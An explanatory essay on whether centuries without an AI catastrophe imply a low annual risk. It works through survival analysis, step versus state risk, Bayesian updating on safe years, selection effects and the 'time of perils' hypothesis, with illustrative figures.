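# Does long survival without an AI catastrophe imply a very low annual risk?

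## The question and the arithmetic of annual hazard

Suppose a world has had advanced AI for 300 years. Its AI systems could have caused an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, at any time in those years, but none has happened. How likely is one in year 301, and do 300 years without one mean that the chance must be very low?

Writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent ruin) have given reasons for three answers. The first is that a long safe record is strong evidence that the danger was always small. The second is that the danger was large but temporary, and a world that has survived this long has outlasted it. The third is that the danger can persist despite a good record, or return after a long absence, so year 301 may be no safer than year 1. People on all sides use the same arithmetic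 but disagree about what to put into it. The arithmetic comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live and machines run.

### Hazard and survival

The annual hazard is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, given that it has not happened before. If the hazard is a constant 1%, the chance of catastrophe in year 301 is 1% for anyone who reaches that year. On the first day of year 1, however, the chance that the catastrophe will happen in exactly year 301 is only about 0.05%, because the world would probably not survive the first 300 years.

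The survival function, S(t), is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t. The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard added up over all the years to t. One formula connects them:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

Here exp(−H) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −H. The reasoning behind it is short. A world with a 1% hazard has a 99% chance of getting through each year, so its chance of getting through many years is 0.99 multiplied by itself that many times. When the yearly hazards are small, multiplying such factors gives nearly the same result as adding up the hazards and taking exp of minus the sum. (Strictly, the formula uses a continuous rate. An annual probability of 1% corresponds to a rate of 0.01005 a year, a difference that nobody need worry about at this scale.)

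*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how to pace AI development, gives an example in months. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. The cumulative hazard and the probability are nearly equal at low levels, but the gap between them grows as the hazard rises. A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, which can exceed one because it is not a probability.

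The table shows the chance of survival under different constant annual hazards. The rates are illustrative, except for 0.18%, which is the annual equivalent of a one-in-six chance per century.

| Constant annual hazard | Survival to year 100 | Survival to year 300 | Survival to year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 4.9% | 0.004% |
| 0.18% | 83% | 58% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

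To convert the risk over a long period into an annual risk, we find the yearly survival probability that, compounded over every year, gives the chance of surviving the whole period. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* was the subject of the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes, including AI, over the coming century. The chance of survival is then 5/6, whose hundredth root is about 0.9982, so the annual hazard is about 0.18%. This conversion is valid only if the hazard is the same every year.

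If the annual hazard is constant, a world's expected future lifetime never changes, however long it has already survived. A world facing a hazard of 1% a year can expect to last another 100 years on average, and if it survives 300 years, it can still expect another 100. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derives this result from the shape of the survival curve.

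Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that a civilization has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if its cumulative hazard, added up over all future time, is finite. Any constant hazard above zero, however small, adds up without limit, so the hazard has to fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite.

For the world in year 301, this leaves a gap in what the survival function can settle. S(300) depends on the whole area under the hazard curve, and says nothing about the height of the curve at its right-hand end. Take three invented worlds, each with a 49% chance of reaching year 300:

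- In the steady world the hazard is 0.24% every year, and it is 0.24% in year 301.
- In the calming world it starts at 1% and halves every 50 years, which brings it to about 0.016% in year 301.
- In the worsening world it starts at zero and climbs in a straight line, to about 0.47% in year 301.

Worlds with the same chance of survival, judged from the start, can have next-year hazards that differ by a factor of 30. Their long-run futures differ even more. If its hazard keeps halving, the calming world has about a 99% chance of never suffering the catastrophe once it has reached year 300. The steady and worsening worlds are certain to suffer it eventually if their hazards continue as before.

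### State risk and step risk

Much of the reason a hazard can be concentrated in some years is the difference between state risks and step risks, a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accumulates with each year spent in a dangerous condition, while a step risk arises once, in the transition from one condition to another. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as its example of a state risk. Without any means of deflection, a large impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. With a step risk, a longer transition does not generally add to the total risk. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. Some writers, including Ord, call this "transition risk", as *a simple model of agi deployment risk* points out.

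*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses heart disease to illustrate the difference between a state risk and a step risk. A patient with severe heart disease faces a state risk, a small chance of dying on any given day that accumulates over time. Bypass surgery is a step risk. It is much more dangerous than a single day with the disease, but the danger is confined to the operation, and a patient who survives can look forward to many more years.

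On a graph of the survival function with a logarithmic vertical axis, a constant state risk appears as a downward-sloping straight line whose slope is the hazard. A step appears as a sudden vertical drop, after which the line continues at the slope set by the new condition. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* concludes that, far enough in the future, the date of the drop makes no difference, provided that neither the size of the drop nor the later slope depends on that date.

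This is why dividing a century's risk by a hundred gives the wrong annual figure when a step makes up most of that risk. Suppose again that the century's risk is one in six and, purely for illustration, that nine tenths of the cumulative hazard falls within the five years in which people first build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The annual hazard is then about 3.2% during those five years and about 0.02% in the other 95. An even spread of 0.18% is too low by a factor of nearly 18 in the five years and too high by a factor of more than nine in the rest. Over 300 years, the even spread leaves a 58% chance of survival, whereas the step followed by a steady 0.02% leaves about 80%.

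Published models of AI development show the same bunching of hazard over a much shorter timescale. Gan considers a "takeoff period" of 18 months, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at almost every cognitive task. Following a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan sets the chance of an irreversible loss of human control over that period at 75% if development runs at full speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same 75% and places three quarters of the hazard in the last three months. This implies a hazard of about 0.02 a month for the first 15 months and 0.35 a month for the last three. These figures are scenario assumptions that nobody has measured, but they show that the average hazard can be far from the hazard in a particular month.

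Superintelligence need not be a pure step, though, and both of these models include both kinds of hazard. In Gan's, the step is training a stronger model with unknown properties, while the danger from a given model continues as long as it is in use, even during a pause in development. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two kinds contribute equally to the 75%. There may also be more than one step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model by the economist Charles Jones in which risky technological development resembles Russian roulette, with each new experiment another pull of the trigger. A world in year 301 has survived its past steps, but no survival formula can determine whether it has more to take.

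### A rate in the world and a belief about it

So far, the word "probability" has had two meanings. The first is how dangerous a world actually is, given its AI systems, its safeguards and the people in charge of them. This is a physical rate, comparable to the failure rate of a type of engine, and it does not depend on whether anyone knows it. The second is how strongly somebody believes that a catastrophe will happen, which philosophers call a credence.

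Published probabilities of AI catastrophe are subjective estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes P(doom), the figure researchers and executives often quote for the risk from AI, as a subjective probability with no historical record behind it and no standard way to calculate it. People also mean different things by "doom". Ord gave a similar warning about his own numbers, reproduced in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, that readers should not take them as completely objective and that they are meant to convey the right order of magnitude.

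Treating a credence as a known rate leads to mistakes over long periods. Suppose an observer gives even odds to two invented annual hazards, 1% and 0.01%, each constant over time. Her credence in a catastrophe in the first year is their average, 0.505%. If she compounds that figure over 300 years, she gets a 22% chance of survival. But neither possibility has a hazard of 0.505%. The chance of surviving 300 years is 4.9% under the higher hazard and 97% under the lower one, which average to 51%. Compounding the average rate therefore gives her less than half the correct probability. It also ignores the evidence from survival, since by year 300 she should have shifted her credence toward the lower hazard.

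### What "implies" can mean

Someone who says that 300 safe years imply a low hazard may be making any of three claims, and they need different support.

The weakest claim is that survival would have been improbable if the hazard had been high. This is arithmetic, and nobody disputes it. A world with a 1% annual hazard has a 4.9% chance of reaching year 300. It does not follow that the hazard was low. Someone certain that the hazard was 1% a year would conclude that the world had been lucky, and would still expect a 1% chance of catastrophe in year 301.

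A stronger claim is that survival is *evidence* of a low hazard. Assessing this claim requires the probability of a given hazard after survival, rather than the probability of survival under a given hazard. Calculating that probability requires a prior view of how plausible the high and low hazards were. It also requires knowing whether people who could not have observed their own extinction can treat their survival as ordinary evidence.

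Another, causal claim is that whatever helped the world survive also lowered its hazard. Perhaps people in year 20 built controls that stopped a disaster at the time and still work in year 300.

Suppose Bostrom's heart patient survives her operation. Her case then illustrates all three. Few patients would have survived a clumsy surgeon, so her survival is some evidence that the surgeon was good. The operation has also repaired her heart, so she is in less danger than before, even if the surgeon was terrible and she was lucky.

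The evidential and causal claims can each be true without the other. Suppose everybody knew in advance that building superintelligence carried a one-in-six risk and that success would make the world safe. Survivors would learn nothing about the size of the risk they had run, but their hazard would now be close to zero. Or suppose advanced AI was never very dangerous, for some technical reason that nobody understood at the start. After surviving for 300 years, people would learn that the hazard was low, but their survival would not have lowered it.

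### When the clock starts

All of these calculations count years of exposure, when AI able to cause a catastrophe exists and could do so, rather than calendar years. If the world in the example had banned and dismantled such systems for 200 of its 300 years, only the other 100 would bear on how dangerous they are. With a 1% annual hazard in those 100 years, its chance of survival would have been 37% instead of 4.9%.

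"Catastrophe" must be defined equally carefully. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone who states a probability must specify the event, the deployment setting, and the time span. It also notes that humans could permanently lose meaningful agency through gradual institutional change, without a sudden disaster. A historian who counted only disasters might record 300 safe years for a world in which people had lost control in year 40. The example excludes this case by stipulating that humans have not permanently lost control during the 300 years.

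People can disagree about when to start counting years of exposure in the actual world. Gan starts at the full automation of software engineering. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, start later still. Adler stresses in his review of the book that their claim is not about today's AI systems. On their account, there have been zero years of exposure so far, so the absence of a catastrophe is no evidence against their claim.

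A more generous count might start with the chatbots of late 2022, which gives about four years. A world with a constant annual hazard of 10%, far above the other constant rates used here, would survive four years about 66% of the time, and a world with a hazard of 1% would do so about 96% of the time. Four safe years are therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. The chance of surviving 300 years at a constant 10% hazard is about 2 in 100 trillion, so a record that long would rule out a steady 10% hazard for almost any observer. But the 300 years are hypothetical, and imagining a world that has survived them is not evidence about the hazard in ours.

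## The view that long survival is evidence of a low hazard

Surviving 300 years would be extremely unlikely if the hazard were a steady 10% a year, and also unlikely, though less so, if it were 2% or 1%. This is the basis for the view that long survival is evidence of a low hazard. Nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI is, so an observer has to spread her credence over many possible hazards. Each safe year shifts some of that credence from the high hazards to the low ones, and after three centuries very little should be left on the high ones.

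Statisticians call the simplest version of this view an exchangeable model. The hazard is constant but unknown, so each safe year lowers the estimate of it. The years are interchangeable as evidence, which gives the model its name, so a safe year 3 counts exactly as much as a safe year 299.

### How each safe year lowers the estimate

Suppose an observer knows that her world is either dangerous, with an annual hazard of 2%, or safe, with an annual hazard of 0.01%, and she starts out thinking the two are equally likely. Her probability of catastrophe in year 1 is the average of the two rates, about 1%. (The rates and starting credences in these examples are all illustrative.)

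After a safe first year, she applies Bayes' rule. She multiplies her credence in each type by the probability that a world of that type survives the year, which is 0.98 for the dangerous type and 0.9999 for the safe one, then rescales the two credences to add up to one. Each safe year lowers the odds on the dangerous type by about 2%, so they halve about every 34 years. After 100 safe years, her credence in the dangerous type is 12%, and her average hazard is 0.12 × 2% + 0.88 × 0.01%, or about 0.25%. After 300, her credence in the dangerous type is 0.24% and her average hazard is about 0.015%.

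If she had started out far more pessimistic, with a credence of only 1% in the safe type, her estimate would still be 1.9% after 100 years, but it would fall to 0.39% after 300 and to practically 0.01% after 1,000. The most persuasive feature of the view is that observers who consider the same possible hazards eventually reach similar estimates however much they disagreed at the start, as long as each gave the low hazard some chance.

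A real observer would allow for many hazards between these two and beyond them. The usual way to do so is with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a shape a and a rate b. Writing λ for the unknown hazard, her prior (her distribution of credence before the record begins) is

prior density ∝ λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Her expected hazard at the start is a/b. The probability of T safe years, if the hazard is λ, is exp(−λT). Multiplying the prior by that probability gives

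density after T safe years ∝ λ^(a−1) × exp(−(b + T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with the same shape a and with b + T in place of b. So

expected hazard after T safe years = a/(b + T)

The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of *b* years in which the number of catastrophes was *a*. The table compares three gamma priors that all start at an annual risk of 1%, along with the even-odds case.

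| Observer | Prior | At the start | After 100 safe years | After 300 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | a = 100, b = 10,000 | 1% | 0.99% | 0.97% | 0.91% |
| Moderate | a = 1, b = 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.09% |
| Divided | a = 0.1, b = 10 | 1% | 0.09% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Two types | 2% or 0.01%, even odds | 1% | 0.25% | 0.015% | 0.01% |

All four observers give the same estimate for year 1, but after 300 years without a catastrophe their estimates differ by a factor of more than 60. The confident observer is nearly certain that the hazard is close to 1%, as if she had already watched 10,000 years and counted 100 catastrophes, so another 300 years without one barely change her estimate. Supporters of the view can reply that nobody has such a record for advanced AI, so nobody is justified in being that certain.

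The disagreement between the moderate and the divided observer is harder to settle. They start with the same expected hazard, but the moderate observer gives 1% credence to a hazard below 0.01% a year, while the divided observer gives it about 53%. The divided observer thinks AI is probably almost harmless but may be very dangerous, and a few safe decades rule out most of the dangerous possibilities. Once T is much larger than b, each observer's expected hazard is close to a/T. The divided observer's a is a tenth of the moderate observer's, so his estimate will then stay at about a tenth of hers however long the record grows.

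In the same model, the probability of surviving T years is (b/(b + T))^a. For 300 years, this is 25% for the moderate observer and 71% for the divided one, compared with 4.9% under a known hazard of 1%. A world with a known hazard of 1% has an even chance of lasting another 69 years, however long it has already survived, whereas the moderate observer, after 300 safe years, gives her world an even chance of lasting another 400.

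Her reasoning is close to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's rule that anything that has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting at least T more. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critical assessment of that rule, derives it from a death rate of exactly 1/T, which is the moderate observer's formula with b set to zero. The paper objects that most things have known time scales, which belong in the prior. Here b is that time scale, and an observer who set it to zero would put the annual hazard at 100% after one safe year. A reasonable person would know enough about AI to reject that estimate.

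### Nuclear war and uncertain discount rates

A forecaster has worked through the contrast between a known and an unknown rate for nuclear war. Commentators had taken an expert credence of around 1% in nuclear war within a year and compounded it as though it were a known rate, which gave a probability of over 50% for the century. To show how far this can mislead, the forecaster took a deliberately extreme credence of 5% a year. Compounding it like a coin flip leaves a 0.6% chance of avoiding war for 100 years. A model that starts at 5% but learns from each peaceful year leaves 17%. (A gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 20 gives almost exactly the same result.)

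With inputs that the forecaster thought more realistic, the coin-flip model gave a 76% chance of war within the century. The learning model gave 57%, which is much lower but still makes war more likely than not. The forecaster also conceded that an exchangeable model is unsuitable over long periods because the underlying risk changes. This limitation matters much more for a thousand years of AI than for one century of nuclear weapons.

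The same mathematics appears in two 1998 papers on discounting, the practice of valuing a later reward less than an earlier one. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) considered rewards that may vanish before the recipient can collect them, as when other animals raid a food store. If the hazard of losing the reward is known and constant, the reward's value should fall exponentially with the delay. People in experiments instead discount as if the hazard fell the longer they had to wait. Sozou showed that this pattern makes sense if the hazard is constant but unknown, because a reward that has survived a long delay probably faced a low hazard all along.

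*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the formula. If the possible hazards λ follow a gamma distribution with a = 1 and mean k, the average of exp(−λt) over them is 1/(1 + kt), a hyperbola. With k at 1% a year, the formula gives the moderate observer's survival probabilities, 50% after 100 years and 25% after 300.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proposed a way to value costs and benefits centuries away when future interest rates are unknown. He averaged the discount factors (what a dollar at that date is worth today under each possible rate) instead of the rates. Over long periods, scenarios with high rates contribute almost nothing to this average, so the effective rate declines towards the lowest possible rate.

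His proof also applies to catastrophes if we treat each interest rate as a hazard and each discount factor as a probability of survival. The weights in his average are then a survivor's credences under Bayes' rule. He also showed that the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the possible rates under the current weights, which measures how much uncertainty remains. In the two-type example, the estimate drops by about 0.01 percentage points in the first safe year, when the observer is most uncertain. By year 300 she is almost sure which type of world she lives in, so another safe year lowers the estimate by only about a hundredth as much.

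Weitzman's result implies that an observer's estimate can never fall below the lowest hazard her prior allows. In the two-type example, this floor is 0.01%. If she had believed that even the safe type had a hazard of 0.1% a year, her estimate would be 0.11% after 300 years and 0.1% after a million years. The gamma priors have no floor, because they allow hazards arbitrarily close to zero.

Allowing for a hazard of zero also makes little difference within a thousand years. Suppose the observer who considers two types of world gives 1% credence to a third type, in which catastrophe is impossible, and divides the rest equally between annual hazards of 2% and 0.01%. Her credence that catastrophe is impossible rises only to about 2% after 1,000 safe years, though it would exceed 99% after 100,000.

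### What a record of T years can rule out

Someone who distrusts all these priors can ask which hazards would make the record surprising. At a hazard h, a world survives T years with probability exp(−hT), which is 5% when h is about 3/T. Any higher hazard would have made such a long record less than 5% likely.

Surgeons use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind doctors that if none of n patients has suffered a complication, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 3/n, provided n is above 30. A surgeon with 300 safe operations can rule out a complication rate much above 1%, but not a lower one. For a world with advanced AI, the upper limit on the annual risk of catastrophe is 3% after 100 safe years, 1% after 300 and 0.3% after 1,000.

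Without a prior, we cannot say that the hazard has a 95% chance of being below this limit. The limit is also a poor estimate of the hazard itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper about estimating the probability of events that have never happened, warns that using the upper limit for the sake of caution may lead to errors in further calculations. If a planner in year 300 adopts 1% as a cautious figure and compounds it over the next 300 years, he will conclude that his world has a 4.9% chance of surviving them. The moderate observer, with the same record, would put the chance at 57%.

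The record is much weaker evidence for distinguishing between hazards well below 1/T. A world with an annual hazard of 0.01% has a 97% chance of surviving 300 years, a world with a hazard of 0.001% has a 99.7% chance, and a perfectly safe world is certain to survive. In each case we would expect far less than one catastrophe in 300 years, so finding none hardly favours one of these hazards over another. It would take about 30,000 safe years to make a hazard of 0.01% as implausible as 300 safe years make a hazard of 1%.

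Whether 300 safe years indicate a "very low" hazard therefore depends on what counts as very low. The record alone is strong evidence against a hazard above 1% a year, but it cannot establish one as low as 0.01%. Anyone who concludes that the hazard is that low is relying mostly on a prior that already gave such hazards substantial probability.

Statisticians have tried to avoid this dependence by designing "noninformative" priors, which should add as little as possible to the data. When the data contain no events, these priors give different estimates. If the prior is uniform over all hazards, the expected hazard after T safe years is 1/T, or 0.33% after 300 years. If the prior density is proportional to 1/√λ, another standard choice, the estimate is half that. A density proportional to 1/λ pushes it to zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that analysts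 should put what they know into the prior and state it openly: "It is better to be candid than conservative". For AI, this would mean arguing about how such systems could cause a catastrophe and what obstacles they would face, an argument that some people hoped the safe record would make unnecessary.

### A falling average without a safer world

So far, each world's hazard has been constant, and only the observer's estimate of it has fallen over the 300 years. Demographers have known for decades that it can be a mistake to describe such a result as a decline in the danger itself. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, developed methods for populations in which some people are frailer than others. The frail die first, so robust people make up a growing share of the survivors, and the population's death rate is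 a poor guide to how any one person's risk changes with age. Methods that ignore these differences underestimate how fast individuals age.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give an example in which 80% of a population faces a constant hazard of 0.06 and the other 20% a constant hazard of 0.01. The average hazard among survivors starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75, although no individual's hazard changes. They suggest that this effect may explain why released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each prisoner may settle down with time, or some may have reformed before release while others never will, in which case the unreformed soon drop out of the group that is still free of new offences.

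The average hazard can fall even while every individual's hazard is rising. Vaupel and Yashin give a case in which the hazards of both groups rise exponentially, one faster than the other. The average climbs to about 6%, drops to just over 1% within a decade as the frailer group dies out, and then climbs again. An observer who saw only the drop would think the danger was declining.

The same selection would apply to worlds. If half of 1,000 worlds with advanced AI were of the dangerous type (2% annual risk) and half were of the safe type (0.01%), we would expect about 485 safe worlds and one dangerous world to remain after 300 years. The average annual risk among the remaining worlds would have fallen from 1% to 0.015% without any world becoming safer, because nearly all the dangerous ones would be gone.

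In the calming world described earlier, the hazard really does fall, to about 0.016% in year 301. That world has the same 49% chance of reaching year 300 as a world drawn at random from the 1,000. Someone who has lived through 300 safe years and knows nothing else about her world cannot tell which account is right, because everything she has seen is equally likely under both.

Under both explanations, the probability of catastrophe in year 301 is about 0.015%, but the risk in later years differs. If selection is the explanation, her world is very probably of the safe type and will continue to face a hazard of 0.01% a year, which gives it about a 37% chance of lasting another 10,000 years. If her world has calmed and goes on calming, it has about a 99% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. The explanations also have different implications for safeguards. In the calming world, something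 that people did may have brought the hazard down from 1%, and the hazard could go back up if they stopped doing it. In a world that was always safe, the same safeguards might have been a waste of money. A politician who cites 300 years without an accident as a reason to abolish them in year 301 is assuming that the world was always safe.

The same confusion arose in a dispute about AI agents in 2025 and 2026. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) looked at tests by the research organisation METR of agents on 170 tasks, many of them in software engineering, that took people different lengths of time. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need fitted the results well, but warned in a footnote that pooling easy and hard tasks could make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Gus Hamilton then fitted a Weibull curve,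 whose parameter k is below 1 if the hazard falls during a task and above 1 if it rises. He found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replied that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show that the hazard declines during a task, because a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising hazards can produce the same curve. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had constant hazards, the fitted k was 0.53. Running the same tasks repeatedly can separate the explanations, because if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, an agent will tend to pass or fail the same ones each time. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence of a declining hazard for any model, and found evidence against it for five leading models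 in one of the two data releases. Both results depend on assumptions that the data cannot verify.

The inhabitants of a surviving world cannot tell from a count of safe years alone whether safety really improved or they are seeing a selection effect, and they cannot rerun their history to find out. They would need other evidence, such as how often their AI systems came close to causing a catastrophe and which safeguards stopped them. If near misses were common in year 20 but rare by year 200, that would favour real improvement over selection.

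### Why sustained danger looks odd to survivors

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that we are unlikely to be in a time of perils, a period of high risk that will soon give way to very low risk for good. Readers discussing his argument online raised a puzzle about the alternative. One asked whether someone who woke from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century would, before learning anything about that world, really expect it to be as dangerous as the 21st.

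The same reader considered cases in which a person's risk of death jumps from about one in 10,000 to one in five. After a gunshot or an infection, the risk usually returns to normal if the victim survives, and after a "curable" cancer it may stay somewhat raised. The reader could hardly think of anyone who faces a one-in-five risk over many periods, and doubted that even prisoners on death row do. These cases make long-sustained high risk look like a very strange hypothesis. They also give little support to the time of perils hypothesis, because the reader found it hard to think of dangers that leave people much safer than they were beforehand.

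Another participant replied that sustained high risk seems strange partly because surviving it is rare. Someone who faces a one-in-five risk of death ten times in a row has about an 11% chance of surviving, so we seldom meet such people. When we meet someone who has lived through a supposedly deadly decade, we suspect that it was less deadly than it looked. That suspicion is reasonable, and it is an informal version of the exchangeable model, but it applies only to survivors. The other possibility, the participant pointed out, is that we have underestimated the risk and will die. Our experience of who survives is therefore a poor guide to how common sustained danger is, and an even worse guide to whether we face it.

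The first reader accepted much of this but added that anyone who looks far ahead should still update on survival at each step, or they will overestimate the risk in later centuries. The reader also passed on a friend's point that ignoring the difference between types of world distorts the value of reducing risk. In the two-type example, the dangerous type can expect to last 50 years and the safe type 10,000, an average of about 5,000. Someone who multiplies that average by the average first-year hazard of 1% will conclude that removing the first year's risk is worth 50 years of expected survival. Calculating the value for each type separately gives about one year, because nearly all the risk is in worlds that can expect short futures anyway.

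## The view that surviving worlds have passed a temporary danger

The second answer to the question about year 301 is that surviving worlds actually become safer. On this view, most of the risk from AI falls in the years when people first build AI more capable than themselves and do not yet know how to control it. A world that has survived long past those years now has a low annual risk, even if its chances of survival were poor at the outset.

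The case is strongest for superintelligence. If people build a superintelligence with goals hostile to theirs, it probably won't need 300 years to defeat them, so they should learn the outcome early. Success would also give people working methods of control and a powerful ally against the next threat, whereas a lucky escape from nuclear war leaves them with the same weapons as before. In year 301, those methods and that ally would keep people safe for as long as both lasted.

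### The time of perils

Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit the astronomer Carl Sagan with the best-known statement of the "time of perils" idea, and name Derek Parfit and Ord among the philosophers who stressed its implications for the long-term future. As they summarize it, technological progress has raised the risk of existential catastrophe, especially through nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI, so people are living through a once-in-history period in which civilization will either secure stability or perish.

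In Ord's version, AI accounts for more than half of the one-in-six total risk. He puts the risk from unaligned AI at about 10% this century, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), compared with about 0.1% for nuclear war and 0.01% for all natural causes together.

Anyone who thinks the risk is high now can hope for a long future only if the hypothesis that the danger is temporary is true. If the risk stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 1 in 80 million. But this doesn't show that the hypothesis is true. Thorstad objects that its supporters have largely asserted it without a strong defence, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree. A defence would have to identify something that lowers the risk and keeps it low.

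### What could bring the hazard down

The danger might end most directly if people solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats superintelligence as a step risk, meaning that soon after people build it, either a catastrophe has happened or they have an aligned system. In this account, an aligned system is by definition not a source of risk, and it could remove the other risks. The argument depends heavily on that definition. Aligning one system does not guarantee that the next developer will align another, and people might wrongly believe they had succeeded.

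Gan models alignment as gradual progress, in which safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. Without that knowledge, the final model of the takeoff period in the main scenario would have about 57 times the hazard a regulator allows, which is roughly 1% a month. Researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times to meet that limit. Each halving would take 2.9 months if a lab devoted all its computing power to safety, though this figure, like the scenario's others, is an assumption. Practically no world would last 300 years at 1% a month, so researchers would have to keep lowering the hazard long after Gan's scenario ends, and what they learned would have to remain valid for much stronger systems.

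Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could also guard against other dangers by advising on decisions that affect the whole world, helping countries avoid war and countering new bioweapons. It would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe most by stopping anyone from building a hostile rival. If it could do that permanently, the world would be in a secure state.

Settlement beyond Earth offers another kind of protection. Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* considers a population that keeps growing, either in numbers or in independent groups. As it grows, the chance of a disaster destroying all of it falls exponentially, so it may survive indefinitely. Sandberg warns that this reasoning may fail if risks in different places are correlated. Suppose each of ten settlements has a 10% chance of destruction in a given century. If their fates are independent, the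 chance of losing all ten is 1 in 10 billion. If there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys every settlement, the chance of losing them all is at least 1%, however many there are. AI could well cause such a disaster. Distance would protect the settlements less from AI than from asteroids, because they might all run the same AI systems, and a hostile superintelligence could send copies of itself from one to another.

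### A drop followed by a gentler slope

In Sandberg's survival curves, if a world has a chance *w* of surviving a step, that step multiplies the survival function by *w*.

Suppose one invented world had a 90% chance of surviving its step and another had a 10% chance, but each then faces a hazard of 0.005% a year. At the start, their chances of reaching year 300 are about 89% and 10%. If they reach year 301, both face the same 0.005% hazard that year. The chance of surviving year 301 after reaching it is the survival function at the end of that year divided by its value at the beginning. Both values contain the factor *w*, the chance of surviving the step, so it cancels, and the danger of the step has no effect on next year's hazard once the step is over.

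This reasoning gives a low hazard in year 301 only if the risky transition is over and the state risk, the ongoing risk in each year, is low afterward. A transition that leaves the state risk unchanged does not make the world safer, and Sandberg suggests that people may want to postpone such transitions indefinitely. If a transition would reduce the state risk, he thinks they should want it sooner, as long as going early does not make it more dangerous.

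Survivors may also be unsure whether they have taken the step. If its date is random, the drop in hazard becomes a smoother decline of the same total size. If a step with a one-in-six risk is certain to come within the first 50 years, it is over by year 301. If instead it is equally likely to come in any of the first 1,000 years, and nobody can tell when it has come, the hazard is about 0.017% in year 1 and slightly higher, about 0.018%, in year 301, after 300 safe years.

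### How fast the hazard must fall

The dangerous period may also have no sharp end, with the hazard continuing to fall as people learn. Indefinite survival is then possible only if the hazard falls fast enough for the cumulative hazard to stay finite.

Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and falls by 2% of its current level each year. The total hazard over all future time is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, so the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is exp(−0.5), or 61%. By year 200, the annual hazard has fallen to 0.018%.

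In the second world, the hazard eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time in years. Its hazard is 0.5/(50 + t), which starts at 1% a year and at first falls at the same rate as in the first world. The table compares the two. All the figures are illustrative.

| Year | Hazard, falling 2% a year | Survival to that year | Hazard, falling as 1/t | Survival to that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
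| 0 | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 65% | 0.33% | 58% |
| 200 | 0.018% | 61% | 0.20% | 45% |
| 300 | 0.0025% | 61% | 0.14% | 38% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 61% | 0.048% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 61% | 0.00005% | 0.7% |

In the second world, the chance of survival falls by about 29% every time 50 + t doubles. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but the doublings never stop, so the chance of survival tends to zero even though the hazard also tends to zero. If a hazard falls as a power of time, its total over all time is finite only if it falls faster than 1/t.

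After 300 years, the first world has a 99.9% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. The second has become safer in every year of its history, but it is certain to suffer the catastrophe eventually and has an even chance of doing so within the next 1,050 years.

### Growth, wealth and spending on safety

Economists have proposed that the hazard may fall for another reason, which is that people may spend more on safety as they grow richer. In a preliminary 2019 paper, Aschenbrenner found that existential risk could then rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains why faster growth can lower the total risk in this model. A larger economy faces a greater annual risk, other things being equal, but a sufficiently rich society would put much more effort into safety. Faster growth can make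 each year more dangerous but reduce the number of dangerous years before that change.

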